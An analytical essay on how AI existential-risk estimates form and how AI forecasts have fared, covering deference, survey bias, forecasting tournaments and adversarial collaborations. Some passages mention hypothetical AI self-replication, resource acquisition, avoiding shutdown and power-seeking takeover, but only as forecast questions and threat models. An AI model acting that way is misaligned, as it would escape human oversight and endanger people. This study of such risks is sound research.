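The best-known case concerns *Democratising Risk*, a 2021 critique of how scholars study existential risk. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who wrote it, reported that some colleagues urged them not to publish it and that people worried it would cost them funding from effective altruist donors. They published it anyway. If such worries are common, they could keep other critics quiet and make agreement look wider than it is. But the dispute was over a critique of methods and institutions, and their account doesn't show that anybody changed a risk estimate.

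Readers may also defer to a writer's reputation, a subtler influence that Ben Garfinkel described in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a forum post from June 2022. Yudkowsky had recently published "Death with Dignity", which presented humanity's early death as virtually certain. Garfinkel thought that it contained no substantial arguments and that a similar post by someone else would have had nowhere near the same impact. If he is right, this resembles the cascade in which everyone copies a respected first speaker, except that nobody knows whether Yudkowsky has better information than other people. But Garfinkel judged the post's influence by the reaction he saw, and had no figures for readers' estimates before and after it.

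Critics have also raised concerns about money. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that effective altruism has become too closely tied to AI companies and too willing to let AI inherit the future, and that humanists should lead instead. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* makes the related argument that wealth from AI companies is funding the groups that are supposed to evaluate them. It compares the result to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator, but says a cooperative community drifted into this situation without anyone choosing it.

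Some of the people involved acknowledge the conflict. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a researcher about to join the company planned to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave or for its shares to lose value, but he recognised "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". A commenter asked why he would take shares at all, since he might have to judge whether a model was too dangerous to release and would lose a fortune if he said it was.

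This kind of pressure would usually lower risk estimates, or at least make people trust their employer more, so it does little to support the charge that the community exaggerates the danger. Some cynics, however, think AI companies profit from fear because it makes their products sound powerful, distracts from present harms or helps them win rules that shut out competitors.

Alexander replies to the cynics that experts without ties to the big companies are just as worried. His evidence includes the 2024 survey of AI researchers, most of them academics, whose median estimate was at least 10%. He also notes that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was debating the danger in October 2013, before the company existed and he worked in technology. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of deep learning, left Google in 2023 to warn about AI and put the chance that it destroys humanity at 10% to 50%.

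This is a good answer to the theory that companies invented the fear to make money. It is less informative about social pressure inside the safety community. Amodei's partners in the 2013 debate were Yudkowsky and other people concerned about AI safety, so company shares were not the source of his concern, but his friends could easily have influenced him. The academics in the survey are better evidence. Most of them have little contact with that community, so their answers show that a person can arrive at 10% without its encouragement. Showing that they are as worried as company staff would require asking both groups the same question. Social pressure could still help explain why the Summit's median was 25%.

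### Pressure to sound reasonable

Fear of looking strange can instead push estimates down. In 2021 a researcher said he had felt uneasy answering a survey the year before, because he was giving 65% to outcomes that he expected respected effective altruists to put at about 10%. He kept his true answers, which he thought were anonymous. But after two conversations with people who might find high figures off-putting, he noticed that he had unintentionally given unusually low chances of transformative AI within ten years.

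If many people lower their public estimates in this way, anonymous surveys should produce higher estimates than signed statements. Another forum user, who kept a collection of published estimates, replied that the figures didn't fit this prediction. One new survey had given high figures, but three earlier anonymous surveys had averaged lower. The first researcher thought only one of the three was a fair comparison, because another dated from 2008 and the third covered AI experts in general. The surveys had different respondents and questions, so a modest effect could still exist.

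An employee of Yudkowsky's institute sent the new survey to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk and received 44 replies. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that the future would be drastically worse because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. Another survey of the field at around the same time had 75 respondents, whose median estimate for an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%. That question also covered deliberate misuse, so its answers should, if anything, have been higher.

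One explanation for the gap is that the employee was known to think the risk was high, which he warned might have influenced some respondents. His colleagues, who gave very high estimates, also made up a larger share of his sample, but that can't account for most of the gap, because the median was still 26% without them and the people who gave no affiliation. The surveys also differed in whom they invited and how they collected answers. The one with the lower median offered a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal.

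The threefold difference between the medians is a measurement, unlike the stories about pressure, but nobody can say how much of it pressure caused. The same problem affects the answers from the 2026 Summit, because some attendees had read memos about human takeover before they answered, as a critic complained under *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*. A better test would randomly split a group in two and send both halves the same questions, one half under the name of a well-known pessimist and the other under the name of a sceptic.

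### Stating a view before deferring

To avoid double counting, Clarke suggests that people say where their numbers come from. Someone might say that they put their own figures into Cotra's model after half an hour's thought, or that they defer to her because she seems to have thought about the question most. In the earlier example, if Bob had told Carol that his 12.5% was Ann's figure, Carol would have counted the argument once and stopped at 12.5%.

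Many forum users keep two estimates. One is an "independent impression", based only on the arguments and evidence they have examined. The other also takes account of what other people believe, and is usually the better guide to action. If people share their independent impressions, listeners can combine them with less risk of counting the same opinion several times.

Independent impressions are hard to separate from deference in practice. A commenter on Clarke's post observed that when an expert gives technical reasons for an AI timeline, listeners may think they are weighing the reasons but actually be trusting the expert. The reasons they hear may also be selective, because the expert may not mention counterarguments and a worried listener may have sought out a worried expert. Even an honest independent impression can therefore reflect a good deal of the community's opinion.

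Another commenter proposed measuring this by asking people for a probability, showing them someone else's, and asking again. Varying whether the other person is an AI expert, a professor in another field or a member of the public would show whose estimates change people's answers most. Showing some participants the same figure without saying whose it is would help separate the effect of trusting the person from the effect of seeing a number.

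Deferring doesn't always move people towards the community's more dramatic views. In a recent forum discussion, a forecaster who gives even odds that AI research will be fully automated within five years said he usually states something close to his independent view, to avoid setting off a cascade of deference. When he accounts for other people's opinions, his range becomes slightly wider and his median date slightly later.

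## Whose forecasts about AI have come true?

Once a forecast's deadline has passed, anyone can compare it with what happened, regardless of whether the forecaster worked it out alone or copied it from a friend. Nobody can do this for p(doom), but several groups have made forecasts about AI progress that are now old enough to score.

### Experts and superforecasters on the same questions

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject-matter experts made and debated forecasts about threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how each group did on the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. Four of the questions concerned tests of AI, and the table shows the probability each group had given to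 the result that AI achieved.

| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, which tests comprehension of long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
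| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups did badly. These figures give Brier scores, where lower is better, of about 0.58 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters. Someone who knew nothing and answered 50% each time would have scored 0.25.

The experts' forecasts were less wrong than the superforecasters', but the difference is easy to exaggerate. On any single question, the experts gave the actual outcome only two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, they would together be about 65 times as likely on the experts' figures. But advances in language models produced all four, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

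The experts' advantage also disappeared outside AI. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts forecast that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air a year and superforecasters forecast 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. In both fields, the experts expected technology to advance faster than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Specialists may tend to expect a lot from their own field, in which case the AI experts' better result was partly luck.

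Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Those rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

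The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, as one would expect if much of each person's error was noise. But the median was no more accurate than extending the trend. Combining the two groups' AI forecasts could not have corrected them either, because both groups had erred in the same direction.

Some of the expert forecasts also come from very few people. Hadshar, who analysed the tournament's AI timelines with the institute, lists only five domain experts on the question of when Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, and nine on the date of a less demanding "advanced AI". Five also answered a question about whether world output would ever jump by more than 15% in a year before 2100, and their median was 25%. When the institute put the same question to participants after the tournament, 23 domain experts answered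 and the median was 5%. The later survey didn't reward accuracy, which may have made people less careful, but the size of the drop suggests that the result depends heavily on which experts answer. The small sample will matter in 2030, when the institute can score the first deadline for Bostrom's verdict. The superforecasters gave it 1%, and the five domain experts on that question gave it 9%.

### A survey of people with short timelines

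The tournament's experts were not chosen to represent the AI safety community. A survey by AI Digest, a site that explains developments in AI, comes closer to representing it. Around the start of 2025, 421 people submitted forecasts for the coming year. AI Digest recruited most of them through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with AI Digest and the team behind *AI 2027*.

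Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% expected this by 2040. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Most had worked in AI or studied it, though usually for five years or less. If the community's worldview makes people overestimate AI progress, these forecasts should have been too high.

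| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
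| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technological advance as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified and clearly underestimated it on OSWorld and Cybench. Epoch AI judged the benchmark forecasts mostly accurate overall. That is fair for RE-Bench and FrontierMath but generous for OSWorld, where the forecast was more than 12 points too low. (Epoch AI raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% after writing its analysis.) Judging by some respondents' explanations, they underestimated progress on Cybench because they didn't extend the existing trend and expected companies to avoid publicising high hacking scores.

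The survey's forecast for FrontierMath was very accurate, but partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI reported that its new o3 model had scored about 25% on the benchmark, up from a previous best of 2%. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered after it. These errors offset each other, so the combined median was almost exactly right.

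OpenAI rated its own models as low, medium, high or critical risk in several areas, and survey respondents also estimated the chance that each rating would rise during 2025. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, and OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion. The forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, about what someone would get by answering 50% to every question. The largest error was on weapons, where many respondents correctly doubted that AI would invent a truly new threat but did not foresee that it could meaningfully help people with only basic training.

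Respondents also underestimated revenue, which was nearly twice their forecast, even though they were more optimistic about AI progress than almost anyone else. The survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that even with the correct figure and the tripling that the more bullish respondents expected, the forecast would have been $19.2 billion, which is still too low.

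They did overestimate how much the public would worry about AI, by a factor of about three. Many may have picked a small round number, but people who care a lot about a danger may also expect others to notice it sooner than others actually do. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in the 2022 tournament, where people who were strongly convinced of AI risk overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of it.

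Respondents could also give a range they were 80% sure would contain the answer. On the five benchmarks, 70% to 87% of these ranges contained the answer, so respondents' confidence was about right, but on revenue only 58% did.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than people who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The group with longer timelines had a slightly better average score, 0.059 against −0.014 on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2, but a gap of that size would often arise by chance (p = 0.39). The result is weak evidence about how well real sceptics forecast, because hardly any took part. Of all respondents, 90% expected human-level machines by 2040, so most of those with "longer" timelines would be considered bullish in almost any other group.

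Something other than benchmark scores may divide the two sides. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize and expects AGI to take decades. They differ over how much a high benchmark score shows about real work, so Erdil could agree with every benchmark forecast in the table and keep his timeline. About half of the survey concerned benchmarks related to automating AI research, which is central to the *AI 2027* worldview. A sceptic writing the questions would probably have asked more about firms, wages and output.

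### Why scorers disagree

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, concludes that over the 18 months to October 2026, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and only company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers organisation, and argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He says his own forecast was also too low. As a member of the institute's expert panel, he had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel predicted, but AI reached 94% by September.

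Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey from late 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium-type problem by the end of 2027.

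Todd drew his questions mainly from his own 2025 article and from the panel. He also scored several forecasts before their deadlines, which biases the results towards underestimates, because a forecast like the one for revenue can be shown to be too low months early but can't be shown to be too high until the year is over. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd's own revenue forecast, $225 billion for the leading companies, may yet prove too high. Early scoring can't explain the larger misses, though. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025, while Todd's above-average forecast for the end of 2026 was 23%.

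Choosing forecasts differently leads to the opposite conclusion. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects what it calls "the loudest public predictions about AI". By September 2026 it had settled five, and only one, a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, had come true. The failures included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code by 2025 and be smarter than any human by the end of that year. Loud predictions tend to be bold, and bold predictions usually fail, so a list like this will make forecasters seem to expect too much from AI even if most people expect too little.

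The two scorers also treat lateness differently. Todd thinks readers would have done well to assume that anything company leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. If a prediction comes true a year late, the Ledger records a miss, while Todd considers the forecaster roughly right about where AI was going. Both approaches are reasonable, but a year's delay should matter to someone who needs to know whether a danger will arrive before a law takes effect.

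*AI 2027* avoids part of this problem because it made many specific predictions at once and its writers later graded them all. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July, Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the figure was nearer 75%. The result depends on the method of averaging. In February, weighting each prediction equally, instead of each category, gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though they considered that a worse measure. They also graded their own work, and some predictions, such as how much AI was speeding up AI research, had no agreed measure.

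The best-known forecast from the AI safety community predicted faster progress than occurred, which fits the charge of bias. But it was closer than most forecasts Todd examined, and it underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. Todd points out that the scenario described its writers' most likely path, which was earlier than their median forecast. Judging them by that path overstates how over-optimistic they were about the speed of progress.

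Forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress. In an earlier analysis, Open Philanthropy tested for bias in forecasts from a tournament about AI progress on Metaculus, a forecasting website. If such forecasts are unbiased, outcomes should fall in the lower, middle and upper parts of the predicted range equally often, and the test showed no sign of a departure from this pattern. That doesn't prove the forecasts were unbiased, but it makes it risky to assume that the underestimates of 2025 and 2026 are part of a permanent pattern.

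The accurate forecasts about mathematics, programming and revenue may amount to a single success. According to Todd, it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would last, and many of his own forecasts fell halfway between the faster trend and the older one. The faster trend continued, so people who had expected it to did well in all three areas, but they would have been wrong in all three if it had stopped.

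### How forecasts moved

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel shows how far these surprises changed people's minds. In the panel's eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute repeated a question from mid-2025 about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Participants used a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

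Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's only from 7.18 to 7.25. The superforecasters, who had made the least accurate AI forecasts in the 2022 tournament, moved the most and roughly halved the gap between themselves and the experts. But individual answers moved in both directions. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15% moved up by more than a level, and 11% moved down by more than a level.

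In the same wave, the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. The institute gives no 2025 medians, so these dates don't show whether timelines shortened. The expert date is 17 years later than the median at the Summit on Existential Security, even though the panel's definition of AGI left out physical work. Part of the gap may come from the panel's higher bar, which required AI to beat the top tenth of professionals.

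The wording of the panel's question may also matter. It asked when most panel members would *agree* that AGI exists, and they might not agree until some time after it does. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, Effective Altruism Forum readers discuss an earlier, similarly worded question. The institute had reported the answers as ordinary forecasts about AI, and it revised its report after readers objected.

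Panel members seem to have kept underestimating short-term progress even after raising their expectations. The institute asked them to forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median forecast in each of the three groups was between three and four hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported a model that reached three hours and six minutes.

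People who publish their own AGI dates have moved them in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that, among the forecasters it tracks, only Todd moved his date earlier during 2025, while everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved theirs earlier. That counts against the idea that the community only becomes more alarmed. But when nearly everyone moves the same way at the same time, they are probably reacting to the same few events or to one another, so their revisions are not independent evidence.

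### From progress to catastrophe

A forecast of catastrophe depends on how fast the forecaster expects AI to advance and how dangerous they think it would be at each speed. Suppose someone considers only two speeds, and puts the risk for 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, the same figures the panel's median expert gave. If they think rapid progress has a 10% chance, their overall estimate is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2%, or 2.8%. If they raise that chance to 50% because of the surprises of 2025 and 2026, their estimate rises to 6%. Even if they become certain of rapid progress, their estimate can't go above 10% unless they also decide that rapid progress is more dangerous than they thought.

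Given this record, people whose risk estimates were low because they expected slow progress have a reason to raise them. That probably includes some superforecasters. The record is much less useful for deciding whether rapid progress carries a 1% risk or a 50% risk. People with either view could have made the same forecast for FrontierMath, in which case a score of 94% doesn't favour one view over the other.

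The Forecasting Research Institute found that accuracy on the 38 resolved questions in the 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-run risk. This is weak evidence against the argument that people who foresaw the speed of AI progress understand AI better and so deserve more trust about its dangers. The questions covered nuclear weapons and hydrogen prices as well as AI, and 38 questions measure a person's skill only roughly, so the tournament could have missed a modest link between insight into AI and views on its dangers.

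Another reason short-run results can't settle the matter is that the tournament's strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. Karger and colleagues, who report this pattern, think it fits people who look for evidence that confirms their views, and who do so more freely when they can't soon be proved wrong. The pattern could also arise without bias. If the danger comes from systems far more capable than those of 2024, a person who expects disaster in 2060 should make ordinary forecasts for 2024.

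People can expect powerful AI without expecting a disaster. In the panel's eighth wave, 70% of superforecasters and 58% of experts thought AI's effect on the US over the next 20 years would be positive. The public expected AI to have less impact, and 42% thought its effect would be positive.

The scored questions about OpenAI's risk ratings were the most closely related to danger, but they concerned what a model could help somebody do, not whether anyone did it. A record of actual harm would be more relevant but would take a long time to build. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a series of independent disasters a 1% chance and another gives each a 5% chance. Each time a disaster fails to happen, the odds shift towards the first forecaster by a factor of only 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. The odds would shift by a factor of ten only after 56 possible disasters in a row had failed to happen.

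## What happens when people with opposed views argue it out?

People who disagree about the chance of catastrophe by 2100 can examine each other's reasons now instead of waiting to see who was right. If everyone in one group makes the same mistake, someone outside it might notice. The Forecasting Research Institute has arranged two such exchanges, one in a large tournament and one in a small group that spent eight weeks on AI alone.

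### Four months of debate

About half of the 169 people in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. Everyone first made forecasts alone, then joined a team made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged the two kinds of team, and finally each merged team looked at other teams' forecasts. People could revise their own forecasts at every stage.

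The organisers paid for accuracy on questions with answers due by 2030 and, to reward persuasion, gave cash prizes to people whose team-mates found their explanations most useful. Forecasts for 2100 were harder to reward, because nobody will know the answers for decades. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had already argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary tournaments suit such questions badly.

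Their substitute was "reciprocal scoring", which pays people for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters will say. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director described a test of the method on 1,500 members of the public. On short-run questions, people paid to predict superforecasters' answers did about as well as people paid for accuracy, and both groups did better than people with no incentive.

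Hadshar gives the final medians for AI. "Catastrophe" means AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and "extinction" includes any fall in the human population to below 5,000.

| AI causes | Superforecasters (88) | AI experts (29 or 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
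| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' estimate for extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, about 37 times for 2050 and eight times for 2100, so the relative gap is smallest for the most distant date. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a paper on whether scientific progress is worth its dangers, treats the tournament's forecasts as the "gold standard" on biological catastrophe, and Karger noted that its results depend heavily on which group's figures are used.

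Experts tended to rate the danger in their own field higher than superforecasters did. Nuclear experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at about 0.5%, while superforecasters put it at 0.07%. But for natural causes such as asteroids, where history provides a usable base rate, both groups said about 0.004%. Experts therefore did not give higher estimates for every risk.

Comparing specialists with experts in other fields is a better way to see whether they exaggerate the risks in their own field. A reader did this for nuclear war in a comment on *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a later study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. The reader's figures imply that nuclear experts' estimate of the annual extinction risk up to 2050 was 1.7 times that of experts in other fields, but 12 times that of superforecasters. People who studied existential risk in general gave a higher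 estimate than the nuclear experts. Most of the gap on nuclear war was therefore between superforecasters and experts of any kind, and had little to do with specialism, though the same may not be true for AI.

The experts were not independent of the AI safety community either. The organisers had advertised for participants on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, and about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Karger called the experts a convenience sample. He suspected some of the most worried specialists had been too busy to join, and three superforecasters told him they were staying out because they thought the experts were wrong. If many people stayed away for these reasons, experts and superforecasters as a whole disagree more than the tournament suggests.

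### How far the two sides moved

The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 fell from 6% at the start to 3% by the end, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap narrowed by about half in percentage points, from 5.5 to 2.6, but by less than a fifth in log-odds. By lowering their estimate, the superforecasters also moved away from the experts' view.

Even the fall in the experts' estimates may have had little to do with persuasion. Karger said news about AI safety during the tournament could have caused it. About 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, which makes any change between the first stage and the last hard to interpret. Karger thought the people who left would probably not have changed their minds much if they had stayed.

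Participants had several complaints about the debate. Commenting under Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one recalled waiting more than a week for replies, and by then he had forgotten his own reasoning. His dozen team-mates were mostly anonymous, and their notes were often hasty. Another had wanted to set up calls because he doubted that anyone could settle such complicated questions in a comment thread. A third wondered whether putting people in teams with others like themselves had made them stubborn. Participants on both sides also complained about competence. One superforecaster noticed nobody who knew much about machine learning, and another participant thought the people worried about AI understood it only superficially.

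Karger read the exchanges as they happened and found some excellent and others childish. In one kind of argument, an expert would cite the estimates in *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster would answer that this was one man's opinion and not evidence. Neither would change their mind. The expert was deferring to someone the superforecaster saw no reason to trust, so they had no shared evidence to discuss.

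In reciprocal scoring, the people who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk, which seems to favour the sceptics. Among AI experts, the top fifth had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, against 3% for AI experts as a whole, but that top fifth was five people. Hadshar also points out that superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small social group whose members have often discussed forecasts together. Their higher scores are therefore doubtful evidence that they are better at judging AI.

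### A smaller group with more time

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other effective altruists recommended the concerned participants. Choosing them this way partly answered the complaint that the tournament's experts had represented the concerned side badly.

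The participants read background material, argued online, and held video calls, some with outside experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

Eight weeks of argument hardly changed either group's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

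Part of the gap might have come from the definition of existential catastrophe, which covered only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. One commenter objected that this included only about a quarter of the AI catastrophes he expected, because AI systems could take permanent control while leaving many people alive. Rosenberg and colleagues replied that they had also asked about a milder outcome, the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years. The sceptics' median rose to 1%, but the concerned group's was 32%, so the groups were still far apart. A question about takeover without mass death might still have brought them closer.

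### What a good question is worth

The participants also looked for cruxes, which in this project were questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. They considered about 40. For each one, participants estimated the probability that the answer would be yes, and the probability of catastrophe if it was yes and if it was no.

These three numbers show how much a person expects to learn. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the risk at 25% and finds a question with a 20% chance of a yes. A yes would lower the estimate to 6.2% and a no would raise it to 29.7%. The two possible estimates, weighted by their chances, must average out at the present one:

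0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

If they didn't, the person would already expect to move in a known direction and ought to move now.

We can measure the value of the answer by comparing the person's uncertainty before and after hearing it. A common measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no event with probability p is its entropy, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero when p is 0 or 1. At 25%, the entropy is 0.811. After the answer, it will be either 0.335 or 0.878, with a weighted average of 0.769. The question therefore removes 0.042 on average, about 5% of what an oracle could remove by revealing whether the catastrophe happens. For at least half the people in each group, Rosenberg and colleagues found a question that would remove at least 5–10% of what such an oracle could.

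A question can teach both sides something without bringing them together. Since neither side expects to move on average, the gap can shrink in expectation only if they disagree about how likely a yes is. (This assumes that the worried person stays above the sceptic whatever the answer.)

In a hypothetical case, Ann puts the risk at 25% and Bob puts it at 0.1%. Ann sees a 40% chance that testers will find a dangerous ability in AI by 2030. Her estimate would rise to 34% if they did and fall to 19% if they didn't. Bob sees only a 1% chance of such a finding, which would raise his estimate to 1%. If Bob is right about the chance of a finding, the gap between their estimates should shrink on average from 24.9 points to about 19. If Ann is right, it should shrink on average by less than half a point, because a finding would raise her estimate too and widen the gap to 33 points.

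The best real question for closing the gap was whether METR or a comparable group would conclude that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. For the median pair of participants, learning the answer should narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. The sceptics thought a yes had about a 1% chance, but said it would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from about 0.1% to 1%.

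The evidence available in 2030 could still change the participants' views more than this low figure suggests. They considered questions one at a time, and several surprises together could move them further. They may also have misjudged how they would react. Karger knew of no good data on whether people can predict their own changes of mind.

The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Concerned participants would change their views most if alignment researchers did, and sceptics if superforecasters did. Neither group gave nearly as much weight to the other's experts. Rosenberg and colleagues think people mostly expected their peers to change their minds only in response to important new information, but social pressure would produce the same answers.

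### What they still disagreed about

Both groups thought powerful AI was likely by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by then, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. The median date for AI replacing humanity as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

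The sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics, and societies that might refuse to deploy dangerous systems. They gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, because of coordinated decisions or prohibitive costs. The concerned group put the chance at 4%. The sceptics also thought that killing every human would remain very difficult, even for an advanced AI.

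The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life very bad, and the concerned group gave 40%. Many sceptics found even their own low estimates for 2100 worryingly high, and one objected to being counted as unconcerned. Much of the dispute was therefore about whether the danger would arrive within a lifetime, although the thousand-year question also covered less extreme outcomes than the 2100 question.

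The two groups based these forecasts on different starting points. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants began with what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which sceptics thought had a poor record in forecasting.

One commenter, a superforecaster who had worked on the original tournament, thought this difference counted against the concerned side. He reasoned that if careful people with good records study a long argument for many hours and remain unconvinced, it is probably weaker than its supporters believe. A participant in the collaboration replied that the institute had chosen these superforecasters for their low estimates, and that their records came from questions settled within months. The commenter accepted the point about selection but noted that the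 tournament's superforecasters had not been chosen for scepticism, and they had not moved towards the experts either. His argument has some force against very high confidence in a long chain of reasoning, but less against people who put the risk at a few per cent, because they already think at least one step is probably wrong.

### Inviting criticism from outside

A long argument is easier to criticise if its author puts a number on each step. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who then worked at Open Philanthropy, did this in his report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He gave a 65% chance that people could build sufficiently capable systems by 2070, 80% that there would be strong incentives to use them, 40% that safe versions would be much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, and 65% that some systems would then seek power in ways that did enormous damage. Each figure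 assumes the earlier steps, so multiplying them gives about a 14% chance that all four happen. Two further steps, from enormous damage to permanent catastrophe, reduced this to 5%. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

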